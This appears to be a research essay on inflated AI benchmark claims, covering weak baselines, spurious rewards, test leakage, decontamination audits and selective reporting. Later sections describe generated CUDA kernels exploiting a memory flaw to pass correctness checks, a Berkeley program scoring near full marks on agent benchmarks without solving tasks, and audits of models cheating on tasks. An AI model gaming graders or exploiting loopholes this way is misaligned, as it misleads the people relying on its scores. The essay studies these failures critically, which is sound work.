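Both teams re-tested models that had already been trained, so their averages don't capture chance variation between training runs. Few of the reasoning papers in Zhang's audit had tested for that variation either. The models were also small by current standards, so the results are better evidence about how papers compare methods than about what reinforcement learning can achieve at a larger scale.

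### Understated starting scores

*Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) compares the scores that seven widely shared papers reported for their models before training with official figures from the models' developers or with the re-runs by Hochlehnert and colleagues. In most of the papers, the reported starting score was so low that the size of the improvement was unclear. In several, the trained model scored below the starting model's properly measured score.

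Chandak and colleagues suggest mundane causes, such as the wrong prompt format, a poor sampling temperature, a short limit on answer length, or a parser that misses correct answers. In that case, reinforcement learning may mostly teach the model to handle the test's format, and fixing the prompt could give the same benefit without training.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), the best-known of the seven, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that carried little or no information about correctness. One reward was a coin flip. Another went only to answers that matched a known wrong answer. A third went to any response that put something in a box, the usual way to mark a final answer. The paper reported a starting MATH-500 score of 49.4%, whereas Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. The last column below subtracts the higher figure from each final score.

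| Training signal | Reported gain | Final score | Lead over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 | 78.5 | 14.2 |
| The model's own majority answer | 27.1 | 76.5 | 12.2 |
| One correctly labelled example | 26.0 | 75.4 | 11.1 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.1 | 73.5 | 9.2 |
| Coin flip | 21.4 | 70.8 | 6.5 |
| Boxed answer | 13.8 | 63.2 | −1.1 |

The coin flip achieves 74% of the gain from correct answers with the reported starting score and 46% with the higher one. The result for boxed answers is too close to call, because Chandak and colleagues quote a slightly larger gain, 16.4 points, which would put the final score just above 64.3%.

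The paper on training with one example has a similar problem. It reported that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500, according to *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, a summary of the critique by Baobao Algorithm Notes. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the same starting model at 51.7%, which would reduce the gain from 37.6 points to 21.9. The summary also describes a paper on rewarding a model for its own confidence. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, the untrained model beat the trained one once the untrained model could give its answer in the standard box.

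These subtractions are unreliable because the two scores come from different test set-ups. If a better set-up would have added 15 points to every model, trained and untrained alike, the reported gains would be correct and only the absolute scores would be wrong. Checking this requires running both models in the same set-up. Chandak and colleagues instead compared published numbers, and asked authors to release their trained models and individual outputs in future. The right starting score isn't obvious either. Qwen's report gives 55.4% for the 7B model with four worked examples in the prompt, but on the full MATH test rather than the 500-problem subset.

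Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, come closer to the needed test. They repeated the training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several of the rewards and measured the untrained model in four ways. Qwen's official chat template, the markup that wraps a question as a user's message, sharply lowered the untrained model's score because that model had never seen the template. Most of the apparent gain from training only restored the performance the model already had without the template. This supports Chandak and colleagues, at least for this model.

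In a follow-up note, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao and colleagues found that using meaningless placeholder text as the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance by 19.4% without any training. This text worked better than Qwen's default prompt and the one Hochlehnert and colleagues used. They acknowledge that papers may report different baselines because of their prompts, which makes absolute scores harder to compare. The result also weakens the idea of a single correct baseline, since even the careful re-runs didn't find this model's best prompt. If the 19.4% is in percentage points, like the other gains Shao and colleagues report, the placeholder text helped almost as much as training on random rewards.

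### Why random rewards seemed to work

A reward assigned by coin flip carries no information about which answers are good, so its effect on any choice of words should average out to zero. Researchers have proposed several explanations for why models still improve, and these matter for any paper that uses the same models and benchmarks. If random rewards can produce a 20-point gain, a 22-point gain from a new reward is little evidence that the new reward is better.

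One explanation involves GRPO, the usual algorithm for this kind of training, which reinforces attempts that score above their group's average. To keep updates small, GRPO also clips them by ignoring any further push on a token once the token's probability has moved a set fraction, often 20%, in that direction. If a token starts at 50%, clipping stops increases at 60% and decreases at 40%, so random pushes still cancel out. If it starts at 85%, the lower limit is 68%, but the upper limit is 102%, which is impossible to reach. Clipping then blocks some decreases and no increases, so a probability that was already high drifts higher.

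Shao and colleagues argue that training on spurious rewards strengthens habits from pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes its reasoning as Python code, although it can't run the code. Before this training, it wrote code in 65% of its answers, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the rest. After training on any of the spurious rewards, it wrote code in about 90% or more of its answers.

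The habit of using code seems to explain only part of the gain. The figures above reproduce the starting score (0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0 = 49.4). If the model used code in 90% of its answers and each type of answer kept its original accuracy, the score would rise to 57.6%. Even with code in every answer, it would be only 60.9%, about 10 points short of the 70.8% reached with the coin flip. The answers written in code must also have become more accurate, perhaps because the model adapted to the prompt format.

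Wu and colleagues suggest instead that the model had seen the test. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the problems correctly without being shown the full question. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size from Meta, were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a test released after the Qwen model, neither model completed any problems. Qwen completed a fifth of the AIME'24 problems and none of the AIME'25 problems, which fits the pattern of gains that appeared on one test and not on the other. If the model has memorized correct answers and already gives them high probability, the clipping bias would tend to make it produce them more often.

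To remove leakage altogether, Wu and colleagues built a test from randomly generated arithmetic expressions with up to 20 steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 such problems and checked it on 300 more. Exact answers were too rare to learn from, because many had long decimals, so the reward gave partial credit:

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

Here a is the model's answer, b is the correct one, and ε is a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. If the correct answer is 100, an answer of 100.5 earns about 0.75. With this reward, the model improved steadily and eventually outperformed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, training was unstable and produced no reliable gain. Rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model.

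Wu and colleagues conclude that leaked problems, rather than strong mathematical ability, explain the gains from spurious rewards. Their experiment makes leakage the most likely explanation but doesn't quite rule out the alternative, because long decimal arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in other ways. For example, writing a word problem as code may help to organize it, but does little for an expression that is already a formula. The AIME results in Shao and colleagues' first version help here because they compare problems of the same kind. On AIME 2024, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct ones 15.3. On AIME 2025, which postdates the models' training data, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

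Other results don't fully fit either explanation. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated that the clipping bias is too small to act as a learning signal, although it makes a model's output less varied. They also obtained gains from random rewards with Llama and QwQ models, which leaked Qwen data can't explain. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that GRPO with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score with one seed and lowered it with another. The score stayed flat, as theory predicts, with two algorithms that follow the reward's average effect more faithfully. Part of the original finding may therefore be due to a lucky run. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this literature, considers the cause unresolved because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. It adds that any reward can look useful when the benchmark is older than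 the model.

Shao and colleagues left the mechanism behind the gains to future work in the first version of *Spurious Rewards*. In the abstract of the February 2026 revision, they attribute the gains to clipping, which they say can amplify habits such as code reasoning. They also say that large gains on Qwen models can come from rewards that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". In the version for a 2026 machine learning conference, they recommend testing new methods on several model families and including a spurious reward as a control.

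That control is easy to run and informative, but simply subtracting its score can mislead. Gao (2026), in *What Does “True Minus Random” Estimate?*, argues that the difference between training on true rewards and training on random ones combines the value of knowing the correct answers with the gain from making the model more consistent. Training can make the model more consistent without an answer key by rewarding its most common answer. In Shao and colleagues' results on MATH-500, rewarding correct answers beat coin-flip rewards by 7.7 points and rewarding the majority answer beat them by 5.7, so knowing the correct answers added only 2.0 points. Since Qwen had probably memorized much of this test, the split may be quite different on new problems.

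### How reliable decontamination is

Developers often say they have removed test problems from their training data. Two audits from 2026 examined how well the usual removal methods work.

Xin (2026), in *What Should We Remove?*, looked for copies of problems from six benchmarks in 16 public collections of mathematics problems for reinforcement learning, which contain about 1.67 million items in total. Two reviewers independently labelled 594 suspicious pairs without knowing which removal rules had flagged them. The table shows how several rules performed on the 146 pairs that Xin set aside for the final test.

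| Removal rule | Flagged pairs that really matched | Real matches found | Items removed from all collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text | 100% | 7% | 82 |
| Exact text or overlapping wording | 70% | 30% | 1,021 |
| The same, plus similar meaning (threshold 0.95) | 82% | 63% | 1,491 |
| The same, plus similar meaning (threshold 0.80) | 16% | 99% | 16,067 |
| Mainly a language model's verdict on suspicious pairs | 98% | 98% | 1,314 |

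A paper that reports only exact matching therefore provides little evidence about contamination. The loosest rule finds nearly all the real matches, but most of the problems it removes aren't matches. In a separate sample, 52 of the 59 items it removed were different problems on a related subject or with changed numbers. The last rule scores very well here, but on the other 448 pairs it fell short of Xin's precision target when unclear cases counted as errors. The share of real matches found also covers only pairs that the initial search flagged, so copies that the search missed don't count against any rule.

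Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3 for items that pose the same task as a test problem in different words. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers had already removed copied test problems in the usual way. The researchers found at least one reworded duplicate for 76% of the problems in a test drawn from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. All the standard removal methods together would have caught 11% of the Codeforces duplicates and under 1% of the MBPP ones. The researchers also found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. The developers have since corrected this.

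Such duplicates can raise scores even on test problems that have no duplicate. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half of MuSR, a set of long reasoning puzzles. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves but stayed flat on a related test of detective stories. The flat result is weak evidence, because Olmo was close to guessing on that test. In a more realistic experiment, duplicates made up only 4 in 10,000 training items, and accuracy on the unseen MuSR problems still rose by 10 to 11 points.

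The two audits partly disagree about what counts as contamination. Xin treats a benchmark problem with new numbers as a different problem, so he counts removing it as a mistake. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test problem, which could include many of those variants. Their results suggest that such items can inflate a score, but deleting every variant of every standard exercise would also delete much of ordinary mathematics. Using a test written after the training data was collected avoids this dilemma for copied problems, though a new AIME still resembles the old ones.

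Wu and colleagues' method of giving the model part of a problem has a similar limitation. Completing the text from memory is strong evidence of a leak, but a model that fails to do so may still have trained on a reworded version. Tu and colleagues repeated the test with more models and also applied it to SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. The Qwen models had a large advantage over Llama on older mathematics tests but no consistent one on SimpleQA, so their success in mathematics is unlikely to reflect a general ability to complete text.

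### Unequal attempts and the pass@k dispute

A comparison is also unfair if the trained model gets more attempts than the starting model. Reporting pass@1 for the starting model and pass@5 for the trained one could show a large gain even if training had changed nothing. Tu and colleagues say this mismatch recurs in the literature. To see how much evaluation choices matter, they re-ran seven published models with the same prompt family and answer checker, and averaged the results over 32 single attempts. Six of their 14 comparisons appear here.

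| Model | Test | Reported | Re-run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3-1.5B | AIME'24 | 46.70 | 30.94 | +15.76 |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B | Minerva | 47.98 | 39.27 | +8.71 |
| Polaris-7B-Preview | AIME'24 | 72.60 | 66.46 | +6.14 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | AIME'24 | 78.60 | 77.29 | +1.31 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | AIME'24 | 50.00 | 51.56 | −1.56 |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B | AMC'23 | 79.29 | 85.70 | −6.41 |

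Tu and colleagues warn that the original papers used different metrics and sampling settings, so the differences can't be attributed entirely to exaggeration. They present the table as evidence that scores are sensitive to how people measure them. The reported score was higher in eight of the 14 comparisons and lower in six, and it was 2.2 points higher on average. On AIME'24, which appears for all seven models, reported scores averaged 5.2 points higher than the re-run scores, while on the other tests they averaged 0.8 points lower. Developers were competing most directly on AIME'24, so they may have been more likely to choose favourable settings or report a lucky run there, though the evidence from seven models is only suggestive.

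The table is also weaker evidence about unequal attempts than the surrounding argument implies. Several developers had averaged pass@1 over 32 or 64 attempts, which reduces the noise in the estimate without biasing it upward. The table includes no starting models, so it can't show how much any gain over them would shrink.

Comparing models with equal numbers of attempts is central to a larger dispute about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. According to Tu and colleagues, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that starting models narrowed or closed the gap with trained models when both got the same large number of attempts. Suppose that training raises the chance of solving a problem in one attempt from 20% to 60%. Pass@1 rises by 40 points, but pass@10, the chance of solving the problem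 at least once in ten attempts, rises only from 89% to nearly 100%. If training instead taught the model to solve problems that the starting model never solves, the trained model would keep its lead on those problems however many attempts both models got.

Hochlehnert and colleagues' data suggest the same for DeepScaleR, the model whose gains held up best. On AIME'24, its lead over the starting model was 9.0 points with one attempt, 0.6 with five and 0.2 with ten. On AMC'23, a test of 40 easier questions, it led by 6.1 points with one attempt but trailed by 1.7 with ten. Hochlehnert and colleagues nevertheless report that gains with one attempt generally carried over to several, and that scores with more attempts fell only when the one-attempt score also fell. The AMC'23 result contradicts the second claim. On AIME'25, however, DeepScaleR kept about half of its lead with ten attempts, so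 training may have improved more than its reliability.

Others reply that the training in these studies was too short or too conventional. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained a model for much longer, limiting how far it drifted from a reference point that was periodically reset. It reports solutions that the starting model did not reach by repeated sampling, with the largest gains on tasks where that model had been weakest. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) found that GRPO tends to reinforce solutions that are already probable. When they gave extra reward to improbable correct solutions, the model proved more theorems when given many attempts. These results make it hard to claim that reinforcement learning can never extend what a model can do. But both groups changed the usual training to get these gains, so their results don't show that a typical paper's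 gain is of this kind.

Another reply is that the metric counts right answers even when the reasoning is bad, and a model can produce such answers with enough attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Wen and colleagues (2025) therefore proposed CoT-pass@k, which counts an attempt only if the answer is correct and the written reasoning is valid. Trained models often show larger gains on this measure. Tu and colleagues note that this happens in settings where training explicitly rewarded the reasoning process, so the metric is again close to the reward. They also point out that the written steps need not match the computation that produced the answer.

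Much of the dispute is about what a paper claims. Most users ask a question once, so a higher pass@1 helps them even if the starting model could have found the answer in ten tries. But to claim a new reasoning ability, a paper needs evidence that the starting model can't match the trained model's results when both get the same number of attempts on problems neither has seen.

### Answering instead of abstaining

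A score can also rise because the model stops declining to answer. Tu and colleagues counted unanswered items on factual questions, then compared accuracy on the items that all models of a given size had attempted. They also measured calibration error (lower is better), the average gap between a model's confidence and the share of its answers that are correct.

| Model | Not attempted | Accuracy on shared items | Calibration error |
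|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| The same size after imitating DeepSeek-R1 | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| The same size with reinforcement learning | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

Counting unanswered questions as wrong can hide an increase in false answers. Suppose a model attempts 600 of 1,000 questions and gets 30% of those right, for 180 correct answers. A second model has the same accuracy on those 600 but also attempts 300 more and gets 10% of them right, for a total of 210. A paper that counts unanswered questions as wrong would report an improvement from 18% to 21%, even though false answers rose from 420 to 690.

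The Qwen models come close to this case, since they answered many more questions and were slightly less accurate on the shared ones. Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to be the cause, because nearly all of the fall in unanswered questions had already occurred in the model that only imitated DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Comparing the reinforcement-trained model directly with the instruction-tuned one would miss this.

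DeepSeek-R1 left 81 questions unanswered, compared with 480 for DeepSeek-V3. It was also 7.1 points more accurate on the questions both models attempted, and better calibrated. Tu and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to R1 attempting more questions. That can explain part of the rise in total score, but not the higher accuracy on the shared questions. They describe accuracy on the newly attempted questions as modest, so the value of R1's overall gain depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. For this reason, their proposed reporting standard includes abstention rates alongside accuracy.

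## Published scores that were found to be gamed

Most of the reasoning papers overstated their gains through weak baselines, lucky runs or leaked problems. In several better-known cases, critics or the developers themselves found that a published score had rewarded something other than the claimed ability. Three mechanisms recur in these cases:

- **Training against the score.** Training makes a model's outputs suit the scorer, whether on purpose or because the test's answers were in the training data.
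- **Choosing the best of many submissions.** A developer tests many versions and publishes only the highest score. This inflates the score even if all the versions are identical, because the highest score is partly luck.
- **A grader that accepts wrong work.** Any search for high scores can find the flaw, even if nobody trains a model.

Repeating the test removes the luck from a selected score but doesn't help with a faulty grader, which makes the same mistake again.

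### Speedups that passed a faulty check

In February 2025 the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses language models to write kernels, the small programs that do a neural network's arithmetic on a graphics processor. The company said its kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch, the standard software for neural networks (*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025).

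The typical speedup was much smaller. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of 1.34x on the 250 tasks of KernelBench, a public benchmark, and 1.52x on the 186 tasks where the system at least matched PyTorch. Sakana did not train a model for this. The system sampled 40 kernels per task, checked their output against PyTorch's, and looked for the fastest one that passed. This is close to best-of-N with speed as the score, so a kernel that wrongly passed the check had a good chance of being selected.

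Outsiders found the problem with Sakana's kernels within days by running them. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims* reports that one user measured a threefold slowdown. Lucas Beyer of OpenAI pointed out that Sakana had run its benchmark twice with wildly different results, which should have made the team stop and think. Another user, main_horse, helped Sakana trace the fault to a memory exploit that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Sakana apologized, tightened its checks and promised a revised paper. It said the system could also exploit flaws in the benchmark's tasks.

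The amended paper says the memory exploit worked in "a small percentage of cases", while the apology had said "a number of cases". Neither gives a count. The amended abstract still claims speedups of at least 50 times for some operations.

The paper's own tables contained a warning sign in the results for the first stage, where the models only had to translate PyTorch code into a working kernel. The figures below use the best translation of each task from any model.

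| KernelBench level | Tasks translated | Median speedup | 75th percentile | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: single operations | 91 of 100 | 0.97 | 1.16 | 39.63 |
| 2: short combinations | 98 of 100 | 1.05 | 1.31 | 112.45 |
| 3: whole networks | 40 of 50 | 1.01 | 1.42 | 3.10 |

Three-quarters of the level 2 kernels were at most 1.31 times as fast as PyTorch, but one from DeepSeek-R1 was 112 times as fast. DeepSeek-R1's median kernel at that level ran at about a quarter of PyTorch's speed. An outlier that large is a reason to read the kernel's code before publishing its speedup.

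The task behind the 112-fold speedup is also suspicious. It applies a convolution, then group normalization, then takes an average. With its default settings, group normalization shifts each group of numbers so that their average is zero, which makes the final average practically zero for any input. A kernel could skip the computation, return zeros and pass a sound correctness check.

A very large speedup can also be legitimate. Sakana's 57-fold speedup was for multiplying by a diagonal matrix, which only requires scaling each row of the other matrix. A correct kernel can be far faster than KernelBench's PyTorch code, which does a full matrix multiplication, so the result mostly reflects a slow baseline.

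METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had already removed trivial or abnormal tasks from KernelBench. Lange and colleagues stated in their paper's limitations section that they had not done so. They kept the full set so that they could compare their results with KernelBench's published ones. That is a reasonable aim, but the comparison then included the tasks that were easiest to exploit.

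In September 2025, Sakana published *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which shows how much exploitable tasks can affect the average speedup. A newer version of the system was run on the 200 tasks in levels 1 and 2. Its average speedup over PyTorch was 3.13x on all the tasks and 1.49x without the exploitable ones. Some of the excluded gains may have been real, so the drop is not an exact measure of cheating.

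The February results came from an earlier system and were mostly medians, so these figures do not correct them. A few fake speedups can greatly inflate a mean while barely changing the median. If 95 kernels have a speedup of 1.3 and five have a fake speedup of 100, the mean is 6.2 but the median is still 1.3. Sakana's median was therefore probably much closer to the truth than its headline claim.

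On the full set of tasks, the newer system also appeared to beat Kevin-32B, a model that another team had trained with reinforcement learning to write kernels. That team had reported its result for all 200 tasks. Finding out which system is better would require removing the exploitable tasks from both results.

Sakana had also released an archive of about 30,000 kernels, which other researchers now use for comparison. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) reviewed the archive's fastest kernel marked as correct for each of 59 problems. If that kernel gamed the test or merely called PyTorch, the researchers rejected it and reviewed the next fastest. KernelBench's developers have also revised their tests, and Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* includes a guideline for checking whether a claimed speedup is plausible.

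### The Llama 4 model that nobody could download

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's score, which works like an Elo rating. When Meta released its Llama 4 models on April 5, 2025, *The Llama 4 herd* (Meta, 2025) cited an Arena score of 1417 in its summary of Llama 4 Maverick. That put Maverick second on the leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

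The announcement attributed the score to "an experimental chat version" in the same sentence that reported it. People could not download that version. The disclosure was easy to miss, even for an expert. The software developer Simon Willison reported the second-place ranking in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, then added an update saying he had overlooked the phrase.

After users raised questions, Arena released more than 2,000 of the model's contests with other models and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that it was changing its own policies. The experimental model's answers were longer and more heavily formatted, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).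 AINews reported that the downloadable version scored below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Meta had a partial defence. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena had not specifically forbidden customized models and that Meta had correctly labelled its entry as experimental. Arena's visitors also preferred the answers they voted for, so the customized model succeeded if the goal was to please them.

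Meta used the score to promote a different model from the one voters had rated, and its readers wanted to know how good the promoted model was. The blinded votes were also not an independent measure, because voters' mistakes, such as overrating a nicely formatted answer, could affect both the tuning and the test.

### Private testing and the best of many

Meta had also tested many other versions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined records of about two million Arena contests with samples collected from the site between January and March 2025. It identified 27 private Meta models on the main leaderboard before the Llama 4 release, and 16 more on the leaderboard for models that read images. Google had ten private models on the main leaderboard. Developers could test such models without publishing all the scores. Meta did not disclose in its announcement how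 many versions it had tested, so readers could not have detected this problem from the announcement.

Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names to show how much luck in the votes can matter. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four models ranked between them. Two versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

Arena objected that the two copies' confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. That is correct, but a developer who can publish the higher of two noisy scores still benefits from the noise.

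The size of the benefit is also disputed. Singh and colleagues describe the result of their simulation inconsistently. They write in a summary that testing 10 variants adds about 100 points, but in the main text that testing 20 adds about 50. Arena's operators point out in *Our response* that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread of quality among the variants, and that the gain depends directly on that spread. They put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

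A rough calculation suggests that Arena's figure is plausible but could be too low for a newly released model. The intervals in the duplicate experiment were about 20 points on either side, which implies a standard error of about 10 if they were the usual 95% intervals. The best of 27 identical models would then score about 20 points, or two standard errors, too high on average. More votes reduce both the standard error and the bias. A lead of 20 points corresponds to winning only 53% of contests, but it can move a model up several places on a crowded leaderboard.

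Arena also argues that the bias disappears as new visitors vote. New votes do reduce it, but if the earlier votes still count, an equal number of new ones only halves the bias. By then, the developer may already have announced the inflated score. Arena said that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes after release. Singh and colleagues wanted a stricter rule that would require Arena to publish every score and limit the number of private tests.

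Arena also argues, more persuasively, that testing helps developers find their best model, which is good for users. Some of the gain from choosing among 27 versions will be real. However, when a leaderboard compares the best of 27 versions with a rival's only entry, the result depends on how many versions each developer tested as well as how good the models are. Arena says any developer may test privately, subject to capacity, but Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories in the period they studied.

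Private testing also gives a developer more of the visitors' prompts to train on. Singh and colleagues trained models with different shares of Arena data and tested them on Arena-Hard, which uses a model as the judge. Increasing the share from zero to 70% raised the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% but helped little on other tasks. Arena correctly replies that the experiment did not measure scores on its own site, where people vote. Still, we would expect training toward one kind of test to produce this pattern of a large gain on that test and little gain elsewhere.

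Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Their evidence for the practice is stronger than their evidence for its effect. They did not have the scores of Meta's private models, and without those scores nobody outside Meta can calculate how much of the 1417 score came from selection. Customization probably mattered more, given how far the downloadable version fell.

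### SWE-bench Verified and remembered fixes

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real bugs. Each task is a bug that the developers of a public Python project have already fixed. The model gets a description of the bug and the code from before the fix, and it passes if its changes satisfy hidden tests. In 2024, OpenAI had experts review 1,699 tasks and chose 500 of them for an improved version, SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of progress in coding.

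In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting the score, and it urged others to stop too. The best published result had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months. OpenAI concluded that these gains increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training.

OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. Some tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as the name of a new function. Others checked for features that nobody had asked the model to add.

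The 59.4% applies only to these difficult tasks. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full benchmark, although tasks outside the audit may have flaws too. These flaws mostly lower scores because they make the tests reject correct work, whereas the fault in Sakana's case let incorrect kernels pass.

The flaws also give an advantage to models that have memorized the original fix, because a model that has never seen it has little chance of guessing an arbitrary function name. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly request, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score had risen in six months, but the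 comparison only gives a sense of scale because earlier models may have solved some of the same tasks.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies, with up to 15 turns per task, about what they had memorized. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. This is good evidence that the models had been trained on at least part of the benchmark. It doesn't show how much that raised their scores, and OpenAI published neither a contamination rate nor corrected scores.

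OpenAI did not accuse anyone of deliberately training on the benchmark. Developers train on large amounts of public code, and the fixes were public. The models were still trained on the test's answers, as with the leaked mathematics problems. Some of what they remember is useful, since a programmer who knows a project's history is better at repairing it, but a high score on old bugs is then weaker evidence of how the model will handle a new one.

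The description of SWE-bench Verified warned of possible contamination, since it said the tasks came from resolved issues in 12 open-source projects. Readers could not tell from a single percentage how much that mattered. A list of solved tasks would have been more useful, because readers could have noticed models passing tests that required names the models had no reason to choose. OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of contamination. Epoch AI, a research organization that runs its own evaluations, labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its page for the benchmark.

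### Full marks without solving a task

In April 2026, Hao Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley presented a program that attacks the scoring of eight well-known benchmarks for AI agents. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the program got full or nearly full marks on six of them, about 98% on GAIA, and 73% on OSWorld, without solving any tasks. Broadly, it exploited poor separation between the agent and the system that graded it.

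Unlike the earlier cases, this one involved no misleading claim, because the team set out to cheat and said so. The result shows that these graders could accept wrong work on a huge scale, but not that any published scores came from exploiting them. A model may never find the flaw, or may find it and still solve the task properly. Estimating how often models cheat in ordinary runs requires reading the records of those runs.

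If a program that does no useful work can score 100% on a benchmark, a model's 90% alone doesn't establish that it solved anything. Readers need to know whether the agent could reach or alter the grading system before they trust the score, and benchmark reports can state this in a sentence.

### When a ranking survives a bad score

There is a serious argument for keeping benchmarks despite these cases. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who wrote a recent book on them, considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable. He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" and has studied both their flaws and how they drove progress anyway.

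In two episodes from Quanta's account, a shared benchmark helped settle an argument that each side could otherwise have continued with its own examples. In 1987, a US defence agency's first speech benchmark showed that the most advanced AI systems of the day could not beat simpler statistical ones. In 2012, a neural network won decisively on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, and set off the boom in deep learning.

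Researchers had reused the same ImageNet test images for years, so many suspected that newer models had adapted to them. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new images by closely following the original procedure. Accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points, but models that had done better on the old images generally did better on the new ones too. The published accuracies therefore overstated performance on new images but were still mostly reliable for choosing between models.

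Hardt's own research shows when this defence fails for language models. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt argue that one family of models can look better than another just because its developers trained it more on the kind of task in the test. They propose giving every model the same task-related training before comparing them, which addresses unequal preparation without anyone having to find out what was in each developer's training data.

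That remedy could reduce the advantage of practising a test's format, but it would not repair a grader that accepts wrong work, and extra training might teach every model to exploit that grader. It also would not help with selective publication, which is unfair because one developer gets more chances than another.

A ranking becomes unreliable when some scores are inflated more than others. Maverick, for example, lost its second place once visitors voted on the version that people could download. Papers on reward optimization have a similar weakness. A reward-trained model gets feedback from its scorer throughout training, whereas the ImageNet researchers used test scores to choose among models but didn't train on the test images.

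## Audits that read the runs behind agent scores

The Berkeley program showed that several agent benchmarks can give full marks for no work, but it did not show how often models cheat in ordinary runs. Finding that out requires reading the rollouts, which are the records of what a model did on each attempt. Several groups have read them since late 2025, usually with another model's help because a run can last for hundreds of steps. Their estimates of how often models cheat on one security benchmark range from 0.3% to 37.1%.

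In these audits, cheating means solving or trying to solve a task in a way that its designers did not intend, such as looking up a published solution. A model can cheat without breaking any stated rule. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, explains in its *Background* page (2025) that this is because exploiting a loophole makes a score misleading whether or not the model understood that it was doing so.

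### Passes with and without cheating

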